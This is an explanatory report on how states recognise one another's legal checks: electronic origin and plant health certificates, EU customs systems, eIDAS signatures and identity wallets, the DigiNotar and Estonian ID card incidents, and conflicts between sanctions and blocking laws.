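Customs can use the same process after clearance. Suppose that months after the shop sold the wardrobes, Thai customs selects the wardrobes' certificate for a random check, and the Malaysian ministry finds that the Chinese parts cost $31,000 instead of $28,000. The regional content was only 38%, so Thai customs can demand the unpaid $10,000. The shop has to pay for the manufacturer's mistake unless their contract lets it recover the money. Exporters have to keep their records for at least three years for such checks.

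If the ministry's reply doesn't satisfy Thai customs, its officials can, in exceptional cases, ask to visit the factory, but they need the manufacturer's written consent. Thailand has no power over the factory, but it can deny the factory's customer the lower tariff if the manufacturer refuses.

### How the EU matches certificates with declarations

In the EU, customs software can retrieve certain certificates and track how much of the permitted quantity importers have used. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2399* requires member states to connect their customs systems to EU databases for this purpose. It set a deadline of 3 March 2025 for documents covering animals, plants, food, organic products, cultural goods and certain gases. Connections for some other documents, including licences for dual-use exports, are voluntary.

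Suppose an importer has a certificate for 20 tonnes of organic rice. The importer declares 12 tonnes in Rotterdam and gives the certificate's reference number. The software retrieves the certificate, confirms that it covers at least 12 tonnes and reserves that amount. When Dutch customs releases the rice, the database marks the 12 tonnes as used. If the importer then declares 10 tonnes in Hamburg under the same certificate, the reservation fails because only 8 remain. With a paper certificate, officers in Hamburg might not have known about the shipment to Rotterdam.

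*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2145* (European Commission, 2024) sets out the detailed rules. If customs doesn't release the goods, the reserved quantity becomes available again. If someone corrects or cancels the declaration after clearance, the database adjusts the amount used. In exceptional circumstances, customs officers can override the automatic check, but they take full responsibility.

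The software can detect a missing certificate or an excessive quantity, but people still have to judge whether rice is organic. For food, plants and animals that need border checks, EU inspectors record their decision in an entry document, and customs software then looks for that document.

The ASEAN system delivers a certificate from one state to another, and the receiving state makes its own decision. The EU system allows 27 national customs services to use the same records under common EU law, but it does not give a foreign certificate any additional authority.

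The EU system will also take some time to become a full single window for traders. Under the 2022 regulation, member states don't have to offer the combined filing channel for customs and other requirements until 13 December 2031, and even then only for selected documents.

### Stopping cargo before it leaves

The EU also checks goods while they are still abroad. Its Import Control System 2 (ICS2) collects safety and security data through an entry summary declaration. If the wardrobes were going by container ship from Malaysia to Germany, EU customs would need this declaration at least 24 hours before loading.

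Since 1 June 2026, all goods entering the EU have needed a declaration, whatever the means of transport. For air cargo, carriers must submit a minimum set of data before loading and the rest before arrival. Customs authorities use the data to assess the risk. They can ask for more information, require screening of high-risk air cargo or mail, or order a carrier not to load the goods. According to the European Commission, the risk assessment can't resume until someone answers the authorities' request.

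An order not to load takes effect in a Malaysian port, although the EU has no officers there to enforce it. The EU can rely on the carrier to comply because the carrier's ships use European ports, where customs can refuse the cargo or impose penalties. Banks enforce American sanctions abroad for much the same reason.

Since 30 September, the Danish shipping company Maersk has refused to confirm EU-bound cargo for loading without a reference number from EU customs (Maersk, 2026). The number shows that customs has registered a declaration, but not that officials have found the cargo safe.

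The requirement also covers goods that only pass through the EU. If the wardrobes were going to Morocco on a ship that stopped in Spain, the EU would become one of the jurisdictions concerned even though nobody there had bought anything. The choice of route can add a jurisdiction, as it can with Agorá's payment paths.

The Commission's examples from 2025 include the seizure of nearly two tonnes of cannabis and more than 360 kilograms of cocaine at Luxembourg Airport. These cases suggest that the data helps officers choose what to inspect. The Commission doesn't give the number of false alarms, so it is unclear how often officers delay lawful cargo.

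They are also cases where officers caught the goods in Europe rather than abroad. It makes sense to stop a bomb before it is loaded, but a smuggler whose cocaine never leaves the port may be able to keep it and try again. Sanctions authorities could have the same problem if Agorá stopped payments before any money moved.

### A shared hub for plant health certificates

A phytosanitary certificate is an official statement that plants or plant products meet the importing country's health requirements. An inspector in Egypt might examine oranges for pests that concern the Netherlands. As in Project Mandala, someone in one country applies another country's rules, but here an official does so after inspecting the goods.

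The electronic version, called ePhyto, goes through a hub run under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC). Countries can connect their own systems or use one that the IPPC provides. The hub passes certificates between national authorities but doesn't check whether the oranges are healthy. The importing country can still inspect them and refuse entry.

By May 2026, 151 countries had registered and more than 100 were exchanging certificates, according to the IPPC's *Strengthening global digital phytosanitary certification* (2026). It reports over 250,000 certificates a month, while a March update from the IPPC (2026) gives an average of 300,000. As with Nexus, each country needs only one connection.

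A fault in a hub can also affect many countries. In January 2026, a problem with renewing security credentials disrupted the service for about 33 hours, and some countries took longer to reconnect. The fault in Malaysia's ASEAN gateway that month lasted longer but affected only exchanges with Malaysia.

National requirements remain much harder to standardise than the messages. Importing countries can ask for additional declarations, such as that an orchard was free of a particular pest, and the wording varies between countries. In March 2026, the IPPC's governing commission agreed to test a way of harmonising the declarations if it has the money. Harmonised declarations would be easier for software to process, but countries could still have different requirements.

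### Estimates of the savings

Much of the avoidable cost of paper certificates comes from mistakes and late deliveries. In Egypt, an orange exporter often sends the certificate by courier after the ship has left. If the certificate arrives after the oranges, the container waits at the border. If it contains a mistake, the exporter may have to go back to the plant health office and pay for another courier.

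In *Investing in trade digitalization*, Prykhodko, Ott and Koroleva (2025) estimated these costs for Egypt, Serbia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. They interviewed exporters, then multiplied the cost of each problem by how often it occurred. For example, if one certificate in 20 were late and each delay cost $1,000, the average cost would be $50 per shipment. They also counted the work of obtaining the paper certificate but left out its official fee, which they assumed would stay the same.

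They estimated that exporters could save $83.50 per fruit shipment in Egypt and $3.70 in Uzbekistan, and that an Egyptian company could save $80,000 to $200,000 a year. They did not compare actual costs before and after the change. Only Uzbekistan had adopted ePhyto at the time, and its exporters still needed paper certificates because their trucks passed through countries that didn't accept electronic ones. In the model, Uzbek exporters saved nothing unless every transit and destination country adopted ePhyto.

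As part of the same research, *Impact of the ePhyto Solution on Global Agrifood Trade* (Koroleva, 2024) tests how exports between two countries vary with the number of electronic certificates they exchange. It uses a gravity model, which estimates trade from the size of the two economies and the distance between them. In data from 2015 to 2023, exports rose only once a pair exchanged at least 57 certificates a year. The threshold was 30 for vegetables, 45 for fruit and 112 for cereals, which suggests that faster paperwork matters more for goods that spoil.

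The exact thresholds deserve some caution because two countries that trade more also need more certificates, so part of the relationship may come from trade increasing the use of ePhyto. *Sanitary And Phytosanitary Electronic Certificates*, a study for the OECD by Laget and Deuss, also used a gravity model and found that electronic certificates for plant health, animal health and food safety significantly increased trade. That supports the general conclusion but doesn't confirm Koroleva's thresholds.

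### Why the law lags behind the technology

Authorities have often exchanged electronic certificates for years before traders could rely on them without paper or were required to use them. KKCCCI, a Malaysian chamber of commerce, announced that Malaysia would join the live exchange of Form D in January 2018. In 2021, businesses were still asking ASEAN to set an end date for paper forms.

| Place | Electronic exchange | Legal or practical delay |
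|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Malaysia joined in 2018 | All ten countries then in ASEAN fully exchanged Form D only from 2024 |
| EU | Voluntary certificate exchange began in 2017 | First compulsory connections were due in March 2025 |
| Serbia | Digital plant health certificates were available within the Western Balkans | Paper was still compulsory when Prykhodko and colleagues' team visited |
| Ukraine | Tests of ePhyto began in May 2024 | The country still had to update its plant quarantine law |
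| Uzbekistan | Authorities issued electronic and paper certificates together | Transit countries still required paper |

One reason is that a test message has no legal consequences. Engineers in Malaysia and Thailand can exchange sample forms without changing what anyone owes. Once Thai customs accepts an electronic Form D as proof of origin, the message can be worth $10,000 to the shop. Officials then have to know who issued the form, whether anyone has altered it, and whether a court would accept it as evidence in a fraud case.

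Older laws may require an original document, a stamp or a handwritten signature. Several ministries may have to change their rules, and a change in one country isn't enough if the other still requires paper. Countries must also decide whether to accept one another's electronic signatures. EU members accept each other's under eIDAS.

A rule that assumes the trader has a certificate may need rewriting even when software can retrieve it. The EU's customs code, for example, required importers to have supporting documents in their possession when they filed a declaration. The EU had to change the code so that documents count as being in the importer's possession if customs can obtain the data through the certificate system.

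Outages give officials a reason to keep paper as a backup. But if traders have to prepare both versions every time, the electronic certificate adds work and saves them very little, which makes it harder to persuade them to switch.

The Framework Agreement on Facilitation of Cross-border Paperless Trade in Asia and the Pacific is a United Nations treaty adopted in 2016 and in force since February 2021. It binds only the states that join it, which must recognise one another's electronic trade documents "on the basis of a substantially equivalent level of reliability". UNCITRAL's 2001 model law used the same test for foreign electronic signatures.

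The test is whether two countries' methods identify the issuer and reveal changes to the document about equally well, so their technology can differ. One country might keep its officials' signing keys on smart cards, while another keeps them on a secure server. Comparing the methods could involve checking how each country verifies its officials' identities, protects the keys and audits the system.

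The agreement obliges its parties to recognise electronic documents, but they still have to agree, through its institutions, how reliable those documents must be. The duty concerns the reliability of the electronic document, not whether its contents are correct. Thai customs could accept that a Form D came from the Malaysian ministry and still refuse the lower tariff because the wardrobes contained too many Chinese parts.

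## eIDAS, where one country's check counts in the others

*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, requires EU countries to accept electronic signatures from any provider that another member state has approved. They may not require a second approval. The regulation has applied to these signatures since July 2016. It gives EU countries less freedom to reject one another's signatures than Thai customs has to reject a Malaysian certificate. eIDAS comes closest to full mutual recognition, though for a narrow set of facts.

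eIDAS regulates trust services, such as issuing certificates for signatures, which let others rely on an electronic document or identity. It has three levels of signature. The European Commission's *eSignature FAQ* gives a name typed under an email as a possible example of the simplest. An advanced signature identifies the signer and reveals any later change to the document. A qualified signature must also come from a certified device, such as a suitable identity card, and have a certificate from an approved provider.

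### Checking an Estonian signature in Germany

Suppose the German furniture retailer orders tables from a company in Estonia, whose director signs the contract with an Estonian identity card. The signing software calculates a hash of the contract, and the card uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The director's certificate contains the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

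That calculation shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact text. To find out who it was, and whether the signature is qualified, the retailer's software takes these steps:

1. It downloads the EU's list of national lists and verifies the European Commission's signature on it. The list gives the location of each national list and the certificates that should have signed it.
2. It downloads Estonia's list and verifies that signature too. As iText's *European Union List of Trusted Lists in validation* explains, software should trust the certificates inside a list only after this check.
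3. It looks up the provider that issued the director's certificate. The provider must have had qualified status when the director signed, so losing it later does not spoil the contract.
4. It follows the certificate chain. The provider's key must have signed the director's certificate, directly or through another certificate in between.
5. It asks the provider whether the certificate was still valid at the time of signing or whether the provider had revoked it, for example because someone stole the card.
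6. It confirms that the key was in a qualified device and that the contract still matches the signed hash.

Several of these steps depend on the time of signing, and a computer's clock is easy to set back. A time stamp from a qualified provider solves this, because EU courts must presume its date is accurate unless someone proves otherwise.

The provider has up to 24 hours after receiving a revocation request to publish the revocation, which takes effect only on publication. If the director reports a stolen card at nine on Monday, a thief could still sign with a formally valid certificate until nine on Tuesday. ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, has one set of validation rules for users who need an immediate answer and another for those who can wait up to 24 hours for newer revocation data.

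*Processing of national Trusted Lists*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, warns that software cannot use a country's trusted list to validate certificates if it cannot read the list or verify the list's signature. The certificates may still be valid, but someone has to establish that by other means.

### What Germany has to accept

If the signature passes, Article 25 gives it the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and Article 24a requires every other member state to recognise it as qualified. A German public office cannot ask a foreign user for a stronger one. A court may not reject a weaker signature merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but it can find the evidence unconvincing.

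This establishes who signed and that the text is unchanged, but not whether the contract is lawful. Article 2 leaves contract law and national rules on form unchanged, so Germany can still require a notary for a sale of land and a paper letter to dismiss an employee. If the Estonian company were on a sanctions list, the signature would still be valid, but the retailer could not legally pay. A certificate with the director's name also does not prove that the director may bind the company.

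The acceptance rule therefore splits in two:

Accept x only if S_h(x) = pass and L_j(x, e_j) = pass for every j in J(x).

S_h is the signature check, which relies on supervision of the provider by its home state h. L_j is everything else that jurisdiction j requires. eIDAS replaces many approvals of the same provider with one, but every L_j still applies.

### Supervision at home

Estonia supervises the providers established there. A new provider needs a report from an accredited auditor, and the supervisor should normally decide within three months. The provider cannot offer a qualified service until it is on the national list. After that, it pays for an audit at least every two years and must report serious security breaches within 24 hours.

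Germany cannot take an Estonian provider off Estonia's list, but German officials who doubt the provider can ask the Estonian supervisor for an inspection or a joint investigation. The supervisor can refuse on limited grounds, for instance that the request is disproportionate.

A qualified provider that breaches its duties under eIDAS is liable for damage it causes the retailer intentionally or negligently, and it has to prove that it was not at fault. Liability is much clearer here than in Project Mandala, which left open who is liable for a wrong proof. But the provider's duties would not normally cover a loss from an unlawful contract.

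### National identities and what a state may refuse

eIDAS treats logging in separately from signing. A state that wants others to accept its national login scheme notifies the Commission, having described the scheme to the other states at least six months earlier. They review it, unless an accredited body has already certified the parts concerned. Each scheme gets a grade of low, substantial or high, depending on matters such as how the issuer verifies identity and how well the login resists misuse.

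Public offices must accept a foreign scheme within 12 months of its listing if its grade is at least "substantial" and meets the requirement for the service. If a German office requires "high", it may refuse an Italian login graded "substantial". It may also refuse any login that is graded "low" or comes from a scheme that its home state never notified. These rules do not oblige private companies to accept foreign logins.

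If someone breaches a scheme, the home state must suspend the affected cross-border login and tell the others. If it does not fix the problem within three months, it must withdraw the scheme. The other states depend on the home state to act quickly, even though admitting the breach may be embarrassing.

### Identity wallets

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* revised eIDAS and requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet. The wallet is an app where people can keep their identity data and official attestations, such as a driving licence, and choose which details to share. It is optional and free for individuals, who can also use it to make qualified signatures.

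Wallets also extend recognition to the private sector. Public services that require an electronic login must accept wallets from any member state. Banks, telecoms companies and other firms that must use strong authentication have until about the end of 2027 to accept them, except for small firms, which are exempt. A business that wants to request wallet data must register in its own country and declare which data it will request, and it may not request anything else.

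Other states review an ordinary login scheme themselves, but for a wallet they rely on certification by a body in the issuing state, so its quality matters a great deal. Certification was a weak point in early 2026, when the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that no wallet had been certified and that no security standard was likely that year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

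EU member states have until 24 December 2026, two years after the first detailed rules took effect, to provide a digital identity wallet. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker by the software company iGrant.io, covers 37 jurisdictions, including some outside the EU. On 26 October it listed three wallets in production and eight in public pilots. Liang (2026) reported Romania's launch in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on certification requirements.

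| Country | State of the wallet in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | App verifies age and identity but lacks the full wallet functions |
| Germany | Public test environment open; launch planned for 2 January 2027 |
| Italy | Wallet in the government's IO app; the tracker marks it "Live / Pending" |
| Latvia | Expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Poland | National app has nearly 10 million users; EU wallet functions promised by the end of 2026 |
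| Romania | ROWallet launched |
| Sweden | First version due on a test platform in December 2026 |

In an assessment on the Council of the EU's site, the wallet was nevertheless the only one of 42 recommendations to show "significant progress". Both accounts can be right, since the assessment counted development and large pilots as progress. For someone who wants to open a bank account abroad next month, the number of working wallets is the better measure. A state that is late with its own wallet still has a duty to accept those of other states, because the regulation does not make that duty depend on having one.

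In November 2025, the Commission also proposed a business wallet, which companies could use to identify themselves, seal documents and exchange official records with authorities across the EU. It could hold proof that the Estonian director may sign for the company, which the director's personal certificate does not provide. Proof of authority is also missing when a company acts through an AI agent.

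### Providers outside the EU

Under Article 14, the EU can recognise providers from a non-EU country as equivalent to qualified EU providers. They must meet the same requirements, and their country must publish a trusted list. Recognition originally required an international agreement. Since the 2024 revision, the Commission can also grant it through an implementing act, which does not require the other country to recognise EU providers in return.

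Even then, software has to translate one country's legal categories into another's. In an example from European Commission slides, a service marked "granted" on a foreign list becomes "recognised at national level" under EU rules. The EU's lists use that label for services without qualified status, so a foreign approval can count for less after translation.

Recognition can also end without any change in the technology. Britain deleted Article 14 from its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* when it left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020. It continued to accept qualified services from the EU, but the EU stopped accepting British ones.

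UNCITRAL's 2022 model law on identity management and trust services is a looser arrangement that countries can enact without sharing a regulator. It gives a foreign identification or trust service the same legal effect as a domestic one if its method is at least as reliable. A country can designate reliable services in advance, or a court can judge the method after a dispute arises. Leaving the judgment to a court lets trade begin without a treaty, but the retailer may learn only in court whether its evidence was good enough.

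### DigiNotar and the browser makers

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, government services and qualified signatures under the EU directive that preceded eIDAS. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and traced use of the Google certificate to about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Attackers could have read the email of people using those addresses.

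DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. It became public in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which was set up to accept only certain certificates for Google's sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days. The Dutch regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified certificates in mid-September, and the company went bankrupt that month.

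Under eIDAS, DigiNotar's silence about its breach would violate the duty to report within 24 hours, and each country must set its maximum fine at €5 million or more. These rules would help with a careless provider but do less about one that hides a breach or has not found it. Audits may not reveal the problem either, since DigiNotar had passed its own.

The home state also had reason to hesitate, because Dutch public services depended on DigiNotar's certificates. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request. The browser makers were a second check. They had their own evidence and less to lose from acting.

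The 2024 revision limits that second check. Browsers must now recognise qualified website certificates. Browser makers may take precautions if they have substantiated concerns about a breach, but they must notify the authorities. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status unchanged, it must ask the browser maker to end the precautions. Hundreds of security researchers objected to the plan in an open letter in 2023. Their concern was reasonable, since a wrongly trusted website certificate can expose users in every country at once. Browser makers should still be able to respond quickly to another DigiNotar if they can substantiate their suspicion.

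### The flaw in Estonian identity cards

In 2017, the fault was in the device. Estonian cards used RSA, a signature method whose public key contains the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key.

A toy key has modulus n = 33 and public exponent 3. The factors of 33 are 3 and 11, so the private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. To sign a hash of 4, the card calculates 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The retailer calculates 16³ mod 33 and gets 4, which matches the hash. Anyone who factors 33 can calculate the private exponent and forge the card's signature.

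Real keys are safe only if the primes are too large and too unpredictable to find. Nemec, Sys, Svenda and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), found that chips from the manufacturer Infineon chose primes of this form:

p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known product of small primes, so an attacker has to search for only k and a, which have far fewer possible values than a random prime of the same size. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing in the worst case. An attacker might spend that much to forge the sale of a house, but would have little reason to do so for an order of tables.

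At the end of August 2017, researchers warned Estonia of a flaw in about 750,000 of its ID cards. The chips could also use elliptic curve keys, which did not have the flaw, so holders could update their cards online or at an office. On 3 November, Estonia suspended the certificates of cards that had not been updated, and holders had until the end of March 2018 to update them. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

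Suspension worked well across borders. A German company's software would have rejected new signatures from the suspended cards without any decision by a German authority. But for the two months before the suspension, Germany had to keep accepting signatures from cards that Estonia knew were vulnerable.

Certification had also spread the risk, because member states accept signature devices that another member state has certified. Slovakia and Spain had issued cards with the same fault, and the researchers found it in certified products dating back to 2012. The revised eIDAS limits certification to five years and requires a vulnerability assessment every two years, which makes such a flaw more likely to be found but does not guarantee it.

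### Changing algorithms in many countries

A weakness in a signature algorithm would be worse than a flawed chip. Validating the Estonian contract means checking the signatures on the central list, the national list, the certificate, the revocation data and the contract. Someone who could forge the signature on Estonia's list and get software to load the false version could make a nonexistent provider appear qualified in every country that relies on the lists.

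On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name any algorithm, so nobody outside a small group can tell whether eIDAS signatures are affected. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

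Ordinary attacks on RSA are also improving. PostQuantum.com reported that in September, engineers using AI coding agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors and factored numbers of 862 and 896 bits. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. These results are a reason to retire 1024-bit keys at once, but a properly generated 2048-bit key remains far out of reach of this method.

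Two cases give some idea of how fast the EU could change algorithms. Estonia needed about seven months from the warning to the final deadline, with one government in charge and a replacement algorithm already on the chip. The EU adopted a new format for its trusted lists on 27 October 2025 and applied it from 29 April 2026, according to iGrant.io's *eIDAS* documentation. *Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)*, from Portugal's public validator, shows the central list in the new version by September.

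Changing the signature algorithm affects signing cards and validation software as well as the file format. Post-quantum signatures are much larger, with one common version taking 2,420 bytes compared with 64 for a typical elliptic curve signature. Many existing cards may not be able to produce them, so states would have to certify new devices and hand out millions of cards. Recipients also have to update their validation software before signers switch. If the Estonian director switches first, the German retailer's software will reject a valid signature.

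If each of the 27 member states independently had a 95% chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that all would be ready would be 0.95^27, or about 25%. States could sign with both the old and the new algorithm during the changeover. Software that requires both signatures stays safe as long as one of the algorithms is sound. If it accepts either signature, it is only as safe as the weaker algorithm.

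In June 2025, member states published a roadmap under which each should start moving to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2026 and finish for high-risk uses by the end of 2030. States could move faster in an emergency, and they could replace the keys used to sign the lists and certificates well before replacing everyone's cards. But the whole system seems more likely to take several years than the six or seven months of the earlier cases.

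Contracts signed with older algorithms need protection before the switch to stronger ones is complete. If someone breaks an algorithm in 2030, they could forge a contract that appears to date from 2026, and genuine contracts from that year would become harder to prove. A qualified preservation service can prevent this by adding a time stamp that uses a stronger algorithm, but it must do so while the old signature is still reliable.

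## When two states give opposite orders

A valid Estonian signature proves who agreed to sell the tables, but each state concerned still decides under its own law whether the sale may go ahead. When those laws differ, a company can usually comply with both by following the stricter one. Sometimes, though, one state punishes a company for going ahead and another punishes it for refusing.

### Three kinds of conflict

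A state can forbid a payment, permit it or require it. Let O_j(x) be the outcomes that the law of jurisdiction j allows for payment x:

- If j forbids the payment, O_j(x) = {refuse}.
- If j permits it, O_j(x) = {pay, refuse}.
- If j requires it, O_j(x) = {pay}.

A company can obey every state only if at least one outcome is in O_j(x) for every j in J(x), the set of jurisdictions concerned.

If the furniture manufacturer is on the American sanctions list but not the EU's, the United States forbids the payment and the EU permits it. A bank that refuses the payment breaks neither law, but the stricter state then decides for both.

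If the EU required the payment, the two sets would not overlap, and every outcome would break a law. States seldom order a company to pay a stranger, but a duty to pay can also arise when a court enforces the retailer's contract or a law forbids the retailer from obeying the foreign prohibition.

States can also disagree about which of them belong in J(x). The United States may claim jurisdiction because the price is in dollars, an American citizen approved the sale, or the goods contain American technology. The annex to the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) summarises one such rule, on re-exports to Iran, which exempts American parts that make up less than 10% of the value of a foreign-made product. A German machine worth €100,000 would be exempt with €9,000 of controlled American parts, but not with €12,000. If the United States has no valid claim over the machine,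 there is no conflict to resolve.

### The EU's blocking statute

A blocking law forbids people to comply with certain foreign laws or orders. The EU's blocking law, Regulation 2271/96, covers only the American laws listed in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran, so a German bank can follow other American sanctions without breaching it.

Article 5 forbids EU companies and residents to comply with the listed laws, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act. The ban also covers the German subsidiary of an American company. Article 4 stops courts and authorities in the EU from recognising foreign decisions that give effect to the listed laws. Article 6 lets a company recover its losses from whoever caused them by applying those laws. Companies must tell the European Commission within 30 days if the listed laws affect their interests. Each member state sets its own penalties.

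The statute doesn't oblige anyone to trade with Iran, but whether a refusal is lawful depends on the reason for it. A company may turn down an Iranian customer because the price is too low, but not to comply with American law.

### Bank Melli v Telekom Deutschland

Bank Melli Iran, which the Iranian state owns, has a branch in Germany and bought telecommunications services from Telekom Deutschland. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

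In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran and restored secondary sanctions. Primary sanctions bind a state's own people and companies, and dealings on its territory. Secondary sanctions expose foreigners to penalties for dealing with a listed party, even if the deal has no other connection to the state imposing them. Bank Melli was on the American list. The EU added the American law concerned to its annex. Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank early, without giving reasons and without an exemption from the Commission.

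The bank sued. The first German court ordered Telekom to continue the services until the ordinary notice period ended, but considered ordinary termination compatible with the statute. On appeal, a court in Hamburg asked the Court of Justice what Article 5 required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) gave three answers:

1. The ban applies even if no American authority has told the company to do anything, because the threat in the law can be enough to make it comply.
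2. A company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason.
3. A court may annul the termination, but not if this would harm the company disproportionately. It must weigh the statute's aims against how likely the company is to lose money and how much. It can also consider whether the company applied for an exemption.

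The Court of Justice left the result to the German court. Its second answer helps the customer a great deal, since Bank Melli could hardly obtain Telekom's internal discussions. The third helps companies with a large American business, which also have the strongest reason to comply.

A hypothetical supplier earns €24,000 a year from an Iranian customer and €500 million a year in the United States. A 1% chance of losing the American business has an expected cost of €5 million a year, about 200 times what the Iranian customer pays. A European fine or damages award would have to be very large to outweigh that risk.

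A company in Telekom's position can still end the contract for a genuine commercial reason, and should keep evidence of that reason. It can also ask the Commission for an exemption on the ground that continuing would seriously damage its interests. The exemption may be hard to get. According to Lupicinio's *JUDGMENT OF THE COURT of JUSTICE ON CASE C-124/20*, the Hamburg court thought the Commission granted exemptions restrictively and that a mere risk of economic loss was not enough. If the company ends up in court without an exemption, it can argue that annulling the termination would be disproportionate.

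### China's blocking rules

China drew on the EU's experience for its own blocking law, the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued in 2021. The rules deal mainly with secondary sanctions, where a foreign state restricts Chinese companies' trade with a third country.

| | EU blocking statute | China's blocking rules |
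|---|---|---|
| What triggers the ban | The foreign law is in the annex | MOFCOM issues an order against a foreign measure |
| Exemptions | The Commission may grant one to prevent serious damage; no fixed deadline | MOFCOM decides within 30 days of accepting an application |
| Private claims | Against whoever caused the loss | Against whoever complied, or whoever benefited from a foreign judgment |
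| Help for those who obey | None specified beyond damages | The government may support companies with significant losses |

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, applies without such an order. Article 12, as quoted by JD Supra, bars any organisation or individual from implementing, or helping to implement, "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue. Regulations issued in March 2025 added detail about the government's countermeasures, which according to Mondaq include fines and limits on trade, investment, data transfers and work permits.

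China first used its blocking rules in May 2026, five years after adopting them. In April, the US Treasury had sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian for allegedly buying Iranian oil. On 2 May, MOFCOM ordered that American sanctions on Hengli and four other refineries "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026). The order binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China, as Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains.

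If one of the refineries had an account at an American bank's branch in Shanghai, American law would require the branch to freeze the account, and the Chinese order would forbid it to do so.

A private lawsuit can create the same conflict without a blocking order. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes a case that began with an ordinary correspondent payment. In July 2023, the Chinese company Haiyue sent about $40 million through two American banks to an oil seller in Hong Kong, but the money never arrived. Seven months later, the US Treasury listed the seller as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the banks told Haiyue that the funds had gone to the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, or that they had frozen the money on its instructions.

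Haiyue, which is not itself on the American list, sued the two banks' Chinese subsidiaries in early 2026. The cases were still pending in mid-2026, so it is not yet clear whether a Chinese court will hold a bank liable for obeying American law. But the lawsuits already show that a bank can't rely on separate subsidiaries to keep its American and Chinese legal obligations separate.

China's Decree 835, from April 2026, goes beyond sanctions. On 15 May, China used it against an EU investigation into whether the security equipment maker Nuctech had received unfair subsidies. The Commission had reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks. The EU was requiring something that China forbade. Morrison Foerster reads the Chinese order as binding people within China, while Debevoise thinks it arguably applies abroad too. China issued a second order against EU subsidy investigations on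 19 August, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026).

An order not to send records abroad can affect a legal check even if nobody has forbidden the transaction. If a Chinese bank is not allowed to send its records to Brussels, an EU authority may lack the evidence it needs to reach a decision.

China has also become quicker to retaliate. CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026) reports that China put 14 EU entities on its export control list within about a day of an EU sanctions package in July. In August, it took countermeasures against seven American entities for assisting US measures against Chinese companies. Private firms that help a foreign state check compliance may therefore become targets.

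### Dollar clearing and BNP Paribas

In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. From 2004 to 2012, it moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned parties. The total penalty was $8.9736 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. The bank also had to part with 13 employees, and New York's regulator suspended dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved.

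Most of the penalty was a forfeiture of $8.8336 billion, the proceeds that prosecutors traced to the violations. The remaining $140 million was a fine of twice the bank's gain from the offence, so the gain was about $70 million and the whole penalty was about 128 times that. After such a case, a bank has good reason to refuse a dollar payment that is only probably lawful.

The legal link to the United States was the use of American financial services. When a bank in New York moves dollars for a Sudanese bank, American law treats this as exporting a service to Sudan, wherever the buyer and seller are. Causing someone else to violate the sanctions is also a crime. In one example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A* (2014), BNP Paribas's Geneva subsidiary got an unrelated bank in New York to process about $10 million by hiding the Sudanese party's involvement.

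BNP Paribas also sent payments through its own New York branch, which gives the United States a much stronger claim to jurisdiction. The Geneva payment is closer to the disputed question of whether clearing dollars is enough of a connection. The plea didn't settle that question, because the bank admitted the offence instead of contesting jurisdiction. The case is also a poor test for honest banks, because BNP Paribas removed names from payment messages, used cover payments to hide who was involved, and continued after its own lawyers had told it that this was illegal.

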